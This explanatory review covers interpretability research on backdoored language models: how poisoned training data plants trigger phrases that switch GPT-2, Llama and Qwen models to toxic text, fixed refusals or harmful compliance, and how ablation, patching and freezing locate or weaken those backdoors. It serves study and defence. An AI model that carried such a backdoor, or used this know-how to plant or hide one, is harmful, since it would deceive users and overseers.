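# How trigger inputs switch a language model into toxic output, and what is still unexplained

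## Triggers, toxic output and what an explanation must show

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Some models write harmless text for nearly every input but produce abuse when the input contains a particular phrase. Researchers call such a phrase a trigger. A trigger can be any word, phrase or string of characters whose presence changes the model's behaviour, even when the rest of the input stays the same.

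Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, measured the contrast in GPT-2 Medium, a small open model they had trained to turn toxic on a three-word phrase. They used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each output was toxic. This probability averaged 0.03 for inputs without the phrase and 0.29 for inputs with it. The 0.29 average doesn't show whether about three in ten outputs were highly toxic or all of them were mildly toxic.

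Toxic output means insulting, hateful or obscene text, but in practice each study counts whatever its classifier or word list scores as toxic. Studies also differ in how they define the attack success rate, the usual measure of a trigger's strength. Lamparth and Reuel use the classifier's average score. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examines triggers that make a model switch from English to French or German, and uses the share of outputs in the target language, which reaches 0.99. Lamparth and Reuel's 0.29 can't be compared with that figure because the two rates measure different things.

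In 2023 Lamparth and Reuel wrote that a description of how such models process their triggers internally, for instance when switching to toxic language, had "yet to be found". Their own experiments began to provide one by tracing much of the effect to the early layers of GPT-2. In September 2026 Antoun and colleagues still called the mechanism between a trigger and its response "less clear" than the observable behaviour.

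### Three kinds of trigger

Someone with access to a model's training data can plant a trigger by altering a small share of the examples so that a chosen phrase comes before toxic text. The model learns to produce toxic text after the phrase, and this trigger-dependent behaviour is called a backdoor. When the trigger is absent, the model should write much as it would have without the backdoor. Planted triggers are useful to researchers, who know the phrase in advance, can run the same sentence with and without it, and can often compare the model before and after the altered training.

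An automated search can also find triggers in a model that nobody has tampered with. The search tries strings of characters on the model and keeps the changes that make toxic output more likely. The resulting string often looks like nonsense. Lamparth and Reuel say their findings do not cover such inputs, which they think usually exploit responses the model never learned, far from natural language.

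An ordinary sentence, written with no ill intent, can also lead a model to produce a toxic continuation. In such cases it is hard even to distinguish the trigger from the topic.

Evidence about one kind of trigger may not hold for another. In a backdoor, training created the link between the phrase and the abuse, and part of the network may be used only for that link. A searched-for string or an ordinary sentence can only act through what the model already contained. The last stage, producing the toxic words, could still be the same for all three.

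Toxic backdoors are also hard to study. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, give two reasons for avoiding them. Training a model to misbehave on cue can damage its behaviour elsewhere, and toxicity is harder to measure clearly than a switch between French and English. Some of the most detailed work therefore concerns harmless language switches. Kulumba and colleagues argue that the evidence also applies to toxic triggers because every trigger poses the same computational problem: the network has to detect the trigger, carry a signal through its layers and redirect the output. However, two models could solve that same problem using different internal components.

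### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The three-word French trigger that Kulumba and colleagues study becomes nine tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 Medium and 4,096 in Gaperon-8B, the English-French model with the language-switching backdoor.

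The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The network consists of layers (24 in GPT-2 Medium, 32 in Gaperon-8B), and each layer adds two things to the stream, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the result as a sum. With *e* for the embedding, *a* for what attention adds and *m* for what the MLP adds, and leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer *n* is:

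h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Most of the tools below depend on this sum, because a researcher can remove or replace one term and see how the output changes. But the terms are not independent. Each layer computes its contribution from the stream at that point, so changing m₂ also changes all the later terms.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It gives each available position a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and writes the weighted mix of information from those positions into the stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at one position without using information from any other. Each of its many neurons has a fixed direction, which it adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. If a neuron's direction points towards insults, the neuron makes them more likely whenever it fires.

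After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

A language model predicts the next token from the final-layer activations at the last position alone, so if the trigger is twenty tokens back, attention has to copy some information about it forward. A toxic reply also takes many runs of the model, one for each token, and the model could return to polite prose at any of them.

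### Tools for looking inside

In mean ablation, a researcher runs a triggered input but replaces one component's output with its average over other inputs, in this case inputs without the trigger. If toxicity drops, the behaviour depended on something specific in that output, but the component may still have no special connection with the trigger. When Lamparth and Reuel ablated the first-layer components of GPT-2, the model stopped producing coherent language, so a drop in toxicity there is little evidence of such a connection.

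Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another. Kulumba and colleagues use three runs: one with the trigger intact, one in which random noise replaces the trigger's embeddings, and a third that repeats the noisy run except for a single component, which receives its value from the intact run. They express the effect as a percentage:

recovery = (patched − noisy) / (intact − noisy) × 100

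Each term is a score for the output, in their case how far the logits favour French over English. A high recovery is direct evidence of causation. However, the copied value is placed among values from a different input, and this mismatch can distort the result. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative scores of their middle-layer MLPs to this mismatch. Lamparth and Reuel had a similar problem in their smallest models, where patching was so disruptive that they called the result inconclusive.

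The logit lens applies the final matrix to the residual stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranking of likely next tokens at each layer, so a researcher can see where toxic words begin to rise in the ranking. But the middle layers may store information in a form that the final matrix cannot read properly. Barez and colleagues also point out that the method cannot establish a cause, because it changes nothing in the computation.

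A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether the input contained a trigger. High accuracy shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may not depend on it, or the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property. A probe can also miss information that the model does use. Kulumba and colleagues found that probes for French classed triggered text as English through much of the network, even though the signal for French was present and having its effect. Researchers can test whether the model uses a probe's direction by deleting it from the vector and checking whether the behaviour changes, which is a kind of ablation.

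A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an internal vector into a small number of active directions, called latents, drawn from a very large learned set. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one recognisable thing. A latent that fires only on triggered inputs looks like a trigger detector, and Antoun and colleagues found some that were almost perfect. But removing these latents from attention and MLP outputs rarely stopped the language switch, and activating them there rarely started it. Some latents in the residual stream did have such effects.

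SAEs have two further problems. First, the autoencoder rebuilds the original vector only approximately, and this alone can disable the trigger. Antoun and colleagues therefore count an ablation only where the rebuilt vector still produces the switch at least half the time. Second, the latents an SAE learns depend on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining the same SAE from a different random starting point often reproduces fewer than half of them. A claim based on a single latent therefore needs other evidence.

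### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour.

Suppose a model insults the user in 90 of 100 replies when the prompt contains the word "teapot", and in 2 of 100 otherwise. A researcher suspects that one attention head, H, copies information about "teapot" to the last position. To test necessity, she keeps "teapot" in the prompts and replaces H's output with its average over prompts without the word. Insults fall from 90 to 10 per 100 replies, so the behaviour largely depends on H. To test sufficiency, she takes prompts without "teapot" and substitutes H's output from a run with the word. Insults rise from 2 to 80 per 100, so H's output recovers (80 − 2) / (90 − 2), or about 89%, of the trigger's effect.

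Ablating a component and pasting in its output can lead to different conclusions. If another head copies the same trace, ablating H might leave insults at 88, although pasting in H's output still raises them to 80. A researcher who tried only ablation would then wrongly conclude that H isn't involved. An MLP in the first layer that helps process every word would show the opposite pattern. Ablating it would stop the insults along with all sensible text, but pasting its output into other prompts would not produce insults.

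In a stricter version of the sufficiency test, the researcher holds everything outside the suspected components at its no-trigger values. H alone would fail this test, because the later parts that turn the trace into insults could no longer respond to it. To pass, she would have to include those parts among the suspected components. A set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour is called a circuit. Barez and colleagues report that in practice a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. They also want researchers to check that an intervention leaves unrelated abilities alone, and that randomly chosen components of the same size do not have the same effect.

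Lamparth and Reuel were candid on this point. They described their results on toxic triggers as compelling but "not necessary and sufficient".

### Five questions for a full account

An explanation must show how a model detects the trigger, carries the signal and redirects the output. For toxic text, it must also show how abuse can continue for paragraphs and why a model that can produce it usually does not.

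1. Where does the network recognise the trigger? A single rare token could carry its own signal from the embedding onwards, whereas a phrase has to be assembled from several positions. For language-switching triggers, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) puts the place in the early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. A good answer names the components and shows that they do not respond in the same way to the trigger's tokens in scrambled order.

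2. How does the signal travel from there to the position that determines the next word? Attention heads have to move it between positions, and the residual stream has to preserve it through the layers. The French probes that missed a working signal are a warning that it may travel in a form nobody thought to look for.

3. What does the signal act on to raise the scores of toxic words? It could feed into parts that already produce insults in other contexts, or training could have built a separate route. Antoun and colleagues suggest that dangerous backdoors may end in abilities that safety training normally holds down. They studied only harmless switches, so for toxic text this is a conjecture.

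4. Why does the toxic style last for a whole reply? Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one particular token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens among the field's unsolved problems. The network might read the trigger afresh at every step. Alternatively, the first insults might make further insults likely, in which case the trigger only has to win the opening words. Deleting the trigger from the text after the first toxic sentence would help to tell these apart: if the abuse carries on, the trigger is no longer doing the work.

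5. Why does the model stay benign without the trigger? Its weights are the same for every input, so the ability to write abuse is there all the time. The makeup of the training data, mostly harmless passages with a few altered ones, explains why such a model would come about, but it does not identify what keeps the abuse switched off. Perhaps nothing does, and the toxic parts merely lack an input that would start them. Or some component actively suppresses them and the trigger overrides it. In that case, knocking out the suppressing component should make the model toxic with no trigger in sight.

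## Early layers and trigger embeddings in a GPT-2 model trained to turn toxic

Lamparth and Reuel made the most direct attempt so far to explain how a trigger turns a language model toxic. They start from the idea that passages with a similar tone produce similar vectors inside a model, so hostile text clusters in one region and friendly text in another. A backdoor must then move a triggered input from the friendly region towards the hostile one. They propose that MLPs in the first few layers do this by amplifying a trace that the trigger's embeddings leave in the residual stream.

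They tested the proposal first on toy models, in which every word has one fixed tone, and then on GPT-2 Medium, which writes ordinary English.

### The models and how they were scored

The toy models have 338,000 parameters in three layers, with four attention heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Their training data consisted of strings of unconnected words in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. One version has 250 positive and 250 negative words, and a second version adds 250 neutral words. Lamparth and Reuel then altered 3% of the strings so that negative words followed one positive word, the trigger, and trained the models further. Positive words still followed the trigger in the unaltered strings, so even a model that had learned this data perfectly would give both kinds of word some probability after the trigger.

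The researchers tested a toy model, using negative words as a stand-in for toxic text. They gave it two words and measured the share of negative words among its ten highest-scoring next words. After two ordinary positive words, the share was about 0.01. When the second word was the trigger, the share rose to 0.35 in the two-sentiment version and 0.23 in the three-sentiment version, so most of the top ten were still positive.

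GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, had already learned English before the experiment. The researchers trained it further on passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted the three-word trigger phrase and, a sentence or two later, a highly abusive sentence. They repeated some of the tests with a collection of web text and got similar results.

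For this model, the attack success rate (ASR) is the toxicity classifier's average score over prompts with the trigger, which was 0.29. The accidental trigger rate, the same average over prompts without the trigger, was 0.03. This was a weak backdoor, since a trigger that reliably produced abuse would bring the ASR close to 1. Every effect on GPT-2 Medium described below is a change from this baseline ASR of 0.29.

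The test sets were also small, at 100 to 150 short prompts, and the results come without margins of error. If most individual scores are near 0 or 1, an average of 0.29 over 125 prompts has a standard error of about 0.04, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

### Where the toy models turn negative

Lamparth and Reuel first plotted the vectors in the three-sentiment model just after the first MLP. Positive, negative and neutral inputs formed separate clusters, and the trigger formed its own, although it is a positive word. Any single word will form a tighter cluster than 250 different words, so the position of the trigger's cluster is more informative than its tightness. It lay apart from the other positive words, which shows that the model already represented the trigger differently from them by the end of the first layer.

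They then applied the logit lens to each component's own output at the trigger's position. For the first MLP, all ten of the top words were negative. The negative share was 0.75 for the third MLP and zero for the second. For most attention heads, the top words leaned positive or showed no clear leaning. This suggests that the first and third MLPs push the model towards negative words.

The running total in the residual stream is harder to reconcile with that account. The share of negative words among the top ten was 0.20 after the first MLP and fell to zero after the second. It rose to 0.21 after the third layer's attention, and the third MLP raised it only to 0.23. Lamparth and Reuel remark on the jump after attention because the attention heads' outputs favoured positive words. One possible reason is that a top-ten count is coarse, so a component can favour positive words overall and still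 lift a few negative ones into the top ten.

Mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average, gave the clearest result for the MLPs and the least clear for attention. The table shows the share of negative words among the top ten after a positive word and the trigger, with one component ablated at a time.

| Component replaced | Two-sentiment model | Three-sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
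| None | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| MLP, layer 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention, layer 3 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| MLP, layer 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every MLP passes the test for necessity, and Lamparth and Reuel conclude that MLPs matter most, but the first layer's attention also passes. The third layer's attention nearly passes in the two-sentiment model, where ablating it lowers the score from 0.35 to 0.08. In the three-sentiment model, however, ablating it more than doubles the score.

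The second MLP gives another reason to interpret the zeros cautiously. Its output favours only positive words, so it can hardly be pushing the model towards negative ones, yet removing it eliminates the effect. Perhaps the third layer cannot work properly without the second MLP's usual contribution to the residual stream. The table covers only triggered inputs, so it doesn't show whether the ablated models could still continue an ordinary negative string with negative words. If they couldn't, the zeros would reflect general damage to the model.

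The averages used in the ablation may explain why ablating attention sometimes raises the score. The researchers computed them over four combinations of ordinary words: positive–positive, positive–negative, negative–positive and negative–negative. The second word is negative in half of these, so replacing an attention layer's output with such an average could bring in some negativity from inputs unrelated to the trigger.

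Lamparth and Reuel also applied activation patching to the three-sentiment model. In triggered runs, they replaced one component's output with its average from runs on two positive words. The negative share fell from 0.23 to 0.03 or less whichever component they replaced, so the test did not distinguish between the components.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the first MLP matters to the backdoor. It held parts of a toy model fixed during the altered training, so that only the remaining parts could learn the backdoor. With its MLPs fixed, the model could still learn one, but it took longer and the result was worse. The best backdoors came from models whose MLPs were free to change, especially when training could alter only the embeddings and the first MLP. The toy backdoor uses the attention layers, but training can create it without changing their weights.

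That finding may be partly due to the simplicity of the task. In these test inputs the trigger is the last word, so the model predicts the next word from the trigger's own position. Attention, the only component that can move information between positions, therefore doesn't have to carry the signal forward. A toy model of this kind can show how a network recognises a trigger and reacts to it at the same position, but not how the signal reaches later positions.

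### Removing parts of GPT-2 Medium

In the larger model, the trigger is a three-word phrase, and the abuse has to come later in the text. Lamparth and Reuel again mean-ablated one component at a time, starting from the attack success rate (ASR) of 0.29.

| Layer | ASR without its attention | ASR without its MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
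| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 stand out, with an ASR between 0.13 and 0.19 when ablated. Ablating the MLP in layer 5 has no effect, and ablating components after layer 8 had no significant effect. Ablating the first MLP gives an ASR of zero, but this is not evidence of a role in the backdoor, because the model stopped writing coherent language without it. The toy models give reason to examine this MLP, since it works most directly on the trigger's embeddings, but ablation cannot separate its role in the backdoor from its role in producing English.

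Removing the second layer's MLP lowered the ASR by 0.13, and removing the third layer's lowered it by 0.16. If the two contributed independently, removing both would have lowered it by 0.29, to zero. The actual ASR was 0.12, hardly lower than with only the third layer's MLP removed. Their contributions therefore probably overlap, perhaps because the third layer's MLP builds on what the second layer's has added. A good part of the trigger's effect goes through neither MLP. With both removed, the trigger still raised average toxicity by 0.11 (the ASR of 0.12 minus an accidental trigger rate of 0.01), compared with 0.26 in the intact model.

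Layers 2 to 6 of 24 are about 8% to 25% of the way through the model. A later paper, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, places the recognition of language-switching triggers in almost the same range, in models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. But this agreement doesn't show that later layers use the trigger in the same way. According to Antoun and colleagues' summary of the earlier work, attention heads in Gaperon-8B assemble the trigger, and the final layer's MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French words. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the final MLP made no significant difference.

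One explanation is that neurons in many layers write toxic vectors, which are directions that make toxic words more likely. Toxic words would then not depend on any single late MLP, because other layers could make up for its loss. Ablating components one at a time cannot detect a function that several of them share.

The same caution applies to attention, which must carry information about the phrase to the positions where the model writes the abuse, because MLPs can't move information between positions. The small drops in the attention column could mean that several layers carry the same information, so removing one has little effect. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, looks for the backdoor mechanism in attention heads. The GPT-2 results don't contradict that approach, since they show only that no single attention layer between the second and the eighth was indispensable.

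### PCP ablation

Removing a component shows that a behaviour depends on it, but not what the component does. Lamparth and Reuel therefore designed principal component projection (PCP) ablation, which replaces an MLP with a much simpler operation to see whether the backdoor comes back.

They begin by recording a component's outputs over many inputs and subtracting the average. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the directions along which these outputs vary most. They keep the top *r* directions, a₁ to aᵣ, each of length one, and replace the whole component with this function of the incoming vector *h*:

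f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂·h)a₂ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ

The product a₁·h measures how much of *h* lies along the first direction. The function multiplies this amount by a scaling factor σ₁ and writes the result back into the residual stream along the same direction. It does the same for the other directions. The researchers choose the scaling factors, which can be negative.

Take a stream of only two numbers. The first measures how strongly the trigger is present, and the second measures how far the model leans towards toxic words. Suppose r is 1, the single direction is a = (0.6, 0.8), and σ is 5. A prompt with the trigger arrives as h = (2, 0), so the trigger is present and there is no toxic lean yet. Then:

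- a·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2
- σ(a·h) = 5 × 1.2 = 6
- f(h) = 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8)

The replacement adds 4.8 to the toxic lean. For a prompt that only faintly resembles the trigger, h = (0.1, 0), it adds 0.24. If σ is −5, it adds −4.8 for the triggered prompt, and the model leans away from toxic words. The single number σ therefore controls whether the trigger shifts the model toward or away from toxic words, and how strongly.

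In the same example, a prompt that is already hostile but contains no trigger, h = (0, 2), gets (4.8, 6.4), so it becomes more toxic and also acquires a false sign of the trigger, because PCP ablation reads and writes along the same direction. A real MLP can read one direction and write another, and it can stay inactive until a signal passes some threshold. PCP ablation can do neither, so it can imitate a backdoor only if the trigger and the toxic lean already share a direction.

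With two directions, the replacement has 2 × (1 + 1,024) = 2,050 parameters in GPT-2 Medium, while the MLP it replaces has several million.

### What the replacements achieved

In the toy models, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the first MLP, the third, or both, and the imitation was nearly perfect on the target score. The negative share after the trigger stayed at 0.35 in the two-sentiment model and at 0.23 or 0.24 in the three-sentiment one. Replacing the first MLP made the models worse at predicting their own data. In the two-sentiment model, the validation loss (the prediction error on held-out data) rose from 5.46 to 6.25, compared with 7.97 before any training. Replacing the third MLP did not raise the loss, so one or two directions are enough to do whatever this MLP does in so small a model.

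They could also weaken or strengthen the backdoor by changing a single scaling factor. With the first MLP of the two-sentiment model replaced, cutting this factor to 60% of its value removed the trigger's effect completely, and raising it to 110% increased the negative share from 0.35 to 0.42.

In the three-sentiment model, they reversed the sign of one factor and halved the other. The negative share after the trigger rose to 0.41, while the share after two ordinary negative words, where the model had been trained to write more negative words, fell from 0.98 to 0.08. So in this toy model, the trigger's route to negative words is at least partly separate from the ordinary one. This may not hold for real abuse in a real language model, and they did not manage a comparable edit in GPT-2 Medium.

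There the results point the same way but are far weaker:

| Model and change to the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 | ASR | Accidental trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, unchanged | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Backdoored, replaced with average outputs | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Backdoored, PCP ablation set to restore the backdoor | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Backdoored, PCP ablation set to weaken it | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Clean, unchanged | 0.00 | 0.00 |
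| Clean, PCP ablation | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Clean, PCP ablation and altered trigger embeddings | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The average outputs had lowered the ASR by 0.17, and the replacement restored 0.07 of that, about two-fifths. Lamparth and Reuel concede that the method recovers only the tendency. They also found that rebuilding more than two MLPs this way was unworkable, since the replacements are linear and the errors presumably accumulate.

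Comparing the two PCP ablations of the backdoored model supports their reading. Both ablations use the same directions and differ only in their scaling factors. The ASR moves from 0.07 to 0.19 between them, while the accidental trigger rate stays at 0.01. If the directions encoded hostility in general, one would expect the stronger setting to make the model more toxic on ordinary prompts too.

### Did the researchers find the mechanism or fit one?

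An automated search set the scaling factors, and a replacement counted as valid only if its toxicity scores matched the original model's. It is therefore unsurprising that the toy replacements reproduce 0.35 to two decimal places. A search that can adjust one or two scaling factors to match a score will often succeed, whether or not the original MLP worked that way. The result does show that a linear operation along very few directions is enough to match the scores, which wasn't obvious beforehand, but it is much weaker evidence that the MLP performs this operation.

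Lamparth and Reuel checked whether the replacement itself might be creating the backdoor. They applied PCP ablation to the second layer's attention module instead of an MLP in the three-sentiment toy model, using four directions to allow more freedom. If their method could produce a backdoor anywhere, changing the factors that scale these directions should have changed the negative share a lot. Halving all four factors raised it from 0.23 to 0.30, and increasing one by half raised it to 0.26. They conclude that the effect comes from the MLPs' activations and not from the method.

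This control is sensible and rules out the crudest version of the objection, but it is narrower than it looks. The researchers write that they varied the attention factors more than the MLP ones, which is true of the two-sentiment model, where the MLP factor ranged from 60% to 110%. However, the most striking MLP result, in the three-sentiment model, came from reversing a factor's sign, and neither of the two reported attention settings does that. The control also covers only the toy models, in which the trigger is at the last position, so attention does not have to move information about it from an earlier one.

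No equivalent comparison exists for GPT-2 Medium. A fair one would run the same search with the same number of factors in two attention layers, or in two MLPs along randomly chosen directions, and measure how much of the lost ASR it recovers. Without that comparison, and with so few prompts, chance and fitting could explain much of the rise from 0.12 to 0.19. The drops from removing single MLPs are better evidence that early MLPs matter, because they are larger, up to 0.16, and involved no search.

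### Trigger embeddings

The other half of the proposal is that the backdoor begins in the trigger's embeddings, before the first layer. The toy models support this, since they learned the best backdoors when training could change only the embeddings and the first MLP.

To test this in GPT-2 Medium, Lamparth and Reuel edited the trigger's embeddings in the clean model. They replaced a random 40% of the numbers in these embeddings with the corresponding numbers from the embedding of a common swear word, so that the harmless phrase's embeddings somewhat resembled those of an insult. Combined with PCP ablation of the two early MLPs, this doubled the ASR from 0.03 to 0.06.

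That is only about a fifth of what ordinary training achieved, and it isn't clear what produced it. The researchers give no score for the altered embeddings on their own. Even with its MLPs intact, a model that represents a phrase as partly a swear word might continue it with coarser language, because coarse language tends to follow swear words. If so, the altered embeddings would show that GPT-2 responds to insults, as any language model does, and would reveal little about how the trained backdoor works.

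The freezing experiments also don't isolate the effect of the embeddings. When the researchers froze the embeddings together with the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 during the altered training, the ASR reached only 0.10, the lowest of any option they tried, but they didn't freeze the embeddings alone. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to look up embeddings and to score output tokens. Freezing it prevents training from changing how the model represents the trigger and how it scores toxic words, and either restriction could have weakened the backdoor.

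### Freezing one MLP during training

The other freezing results are harder to reconcile with the idea of a fixed location. Lamparth and Reuel wanted to see if their findings could help people who have to train a model on data that might contain planted examples. They repeated the altered training several times, each time freezing the parameters of one MLP at their original values.

Freezing the second layer's MLP during training gave an ASR of 0.14, which fits the early-layer account. But freezing the MLP of layer 13 also gave 0.14, and freezing that of layer 16 or layer 22 gave 0.12. Components this late in the network therefore seemed to matter as much as the early ones during training, even though they had no significant effect on the finished backdoor in the ablation experiment.

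The two results can both be true because ablation tests which parts a finished model uses, while freezing changes the course of training and so produces a different finished model. The researchers expected the best place to intervene to shift because when training cannot alter one MLP, it changes other parts of the model instead. On this view, this training procedure put the backdoor in the early layers, and a different one might have put it somewhere else.

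Another possibility is that freezing any MLP slows learning. The toy models took more training steps to acquire a backdoor when their MLPs were held back. The researchers trained GPT-2 Medium for three passes over the data, so slower learning would leave a weaker backdoor whichever MLP was frozen. Training the frozen models for longer would test this. If the ASR rose back to 0.29, freezing would have only delayed the backdoor. Ablating the layers of those models one by one would then show whether the backdoor had moved.

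Freezing a single MLP is a useful defence whichever explanation is right. It roughly halved the ASR, while the validation loss stayed at 3.24 or 3.25, so the model learned the rest of the data just as well. But an ASR of 0.12 is still four times the accidental trigger rate, and an attacker could plant more examples. The researchers say that such defences might only partially remove a backdoor.

### The authors' limits and later tests

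Lamparth and Reuel say their results must still be verified on better backdoors and on larger models than they had the computing power to study. A better backdoor might change the output subtly, for instance by introducing a political slant, and would be harder to locate. They also exclude backdoors that an attacker inserts by editing an MLP's weights directly rather than by training on altered data. The attacker then chooses the location, so findings about where training tends to put a backdoor do not apply.

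They add that their backdoors made the models worse in general, so real attackers would have little interest in them. The backdoor mechanism may also be more scattered in a model whose training disturbed many of its functions than in one where the trigger changes only one behaviour.

No one appears to have repeated the study on a larger model with toxic output. The closest tests involve adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained and attached to an existing model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted a trigger that makes a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 label malicious prompts as harmless. Activation patching located the backdoor in the MLPs of the middle and late layers. This supports the emphasis on MLPs but counts against the emphasis on early layers, although a one-word label is a very different output from longer toxic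 text.

Each MLP in GPT-2 Medium has about twice as many weights as the attention in the same layer, so the MLP and attention ablation results may differ partly because ablating an MLP removes more of the network.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found that a backdoor can remain largely intact even when its ASR is low. They studied adapters whose trigger makes the model produce harmful payloads such as remote shell commands or phishing links. In each attention and MLP part of an adapter, they removed the direction along which the trigger changed the output most, and the ASR fell from 60.4% to zero. A single training pass over five poisoned examples then restored it to between 91.7% and 100%. The prediction error in that pass was 0.399, compared with 2.270 when they trained a new adapter, which suggests that much of the backdoor had survived the edit. Likewise, the fall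 from 0.29 to 0.07 in GPT-2 Medium measures how far PCP ablation suppressed the backdoor, but not how much of it remained in the weights.

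## Attention heads that carry the trigger signal in 7-billion-parameter chat models

Ablating GPT-2 Medium's attention layers one at a time barely weakened its toxic backdoor, but that test would miss a signal that many heads carry together. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in two much larger models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, both trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They conclude that a small set of attention heads turns the presence of a trigger into a signal that switches the backdoor on.

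None of their backdoors produces toxic language. They planted three behaviours:

- **Changed label:** the model puts one category of news story into another when certain sentences accompany the text.
- **Fixed refusal:** the model answers an ordinary request with a set sentence of refusal when a short phrase opens the prompt.
- **Harmful compliance:** the model answers a harmful request that it would normally refuse when a particular word appears anywhere in the prompt.

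Harmful compliance most resembles a toxic backdoor, because the trigger makes the model write text it would otherwise refuse to write. However, the researchers count any reply that contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals as a successful attack, even if the reply is meaningless.

Each backdoor was trained on 1,000 examples, about a tenth of them altered. The training changed an adapter attached to both the attention and MLP weights, so the backdoor could have formed in either.

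### Probes at the last token

The researchers first tested whether the vector at the prompt's last token reveals the trigger. They trained a classifier for each layer to separate triggered from clean inputs. From the first layer onwards, accuracy on new inputs was between 90% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers were either support vector machines with curved boundaries or small neural networks, both of which are more flexible than linear probes.

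Attention therefore seems to carry some trace of the trigger to the last token from the first layer onwards, but this may have little to do with the backdoor. Every transformer mixes information about earlier words into later positions, so a flexible classifier could probably detect the same phrase in a model without a backdoor. Yu and colleagues trained their probes only on backdoored models, so they cannot separate the backdoor's signal from the trace that any phrase would leave.

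When tested on other layers, probes from the third layer onwards worked almost perfectly on neighbouring layers, and those from after about layer 17 also worked on one another's layers. The trace therefore seems to change form in the first half of the network and then remain stable.

### A causal score for each head

To find out which heads matter, the researchers record a head's output at the last token for 96 triggered prompts and take the average. They then run the model on a clean prompt, replace that head's output with the average, and measure how much more likely the planted reply becomes:

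score = P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

Here x is the clean prompt, y′ is the planted reply and n is the number of tokens in that reply. The power 1/n turns the probability of the whole reply into an average per token, so long replies don't score low just because of their length. Suppose the planted reply has three tokens and a probability of 0.001, which is 0.1 per token. If replacing the head's output raises the probability to 0.027, or 0.3 per token, the head scores 0.2. The researchers average this score over many clean prompts.

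This form of activation patching measures how much a single head can activate the backdoor by itself. Most of the roughly 1,000 heads in each model scored close to zero. One of the strongest, in layer 30 of Llama's 32, raised the probability of the fixed refusal by about 0.2 per token.

The score can understate a head's importance when the planted reply is long. To save time, the researchers give the model the whole planted reply and read off the probability of each token, instead of having the model generate a reply, so each probability depends on the preceding words of the planted reply. Once an answer to a harmful request has begun with an agreement to help, the rest is fairly likely whatever the head does. A head that determines whether the model complies may affect only the first few words, and averaging over the whole reply would then give it a low score.

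### Removing the highest-scoring heads

The researchers tested whether the highest-scoring heads were necessary for the planted behaviour by setting their outputs to zero on triggered prompts. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), which here means the percentage of triggered prompts that produced that behaviour.

| Model and behaviour | No heads removed | 1 head | 4 heads | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
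|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, changed label | 100.0 | 98.39 | 98.39 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 75.78 | 60.94 | 39.84 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 |
| Qwen, changed label | 91.94 | 90.32 | 90.32 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.28 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 78.91 | 75.00 | 73.44 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 |

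According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads cuts the ASR by more than 90%. This holds in only two of the six cases, both in Llama. In the other four, removing 32 heads cut the ASR by 9% to 67% of its original value. Qwen's fixed refusal was slightly stronger with 32 heads removed than with 16.

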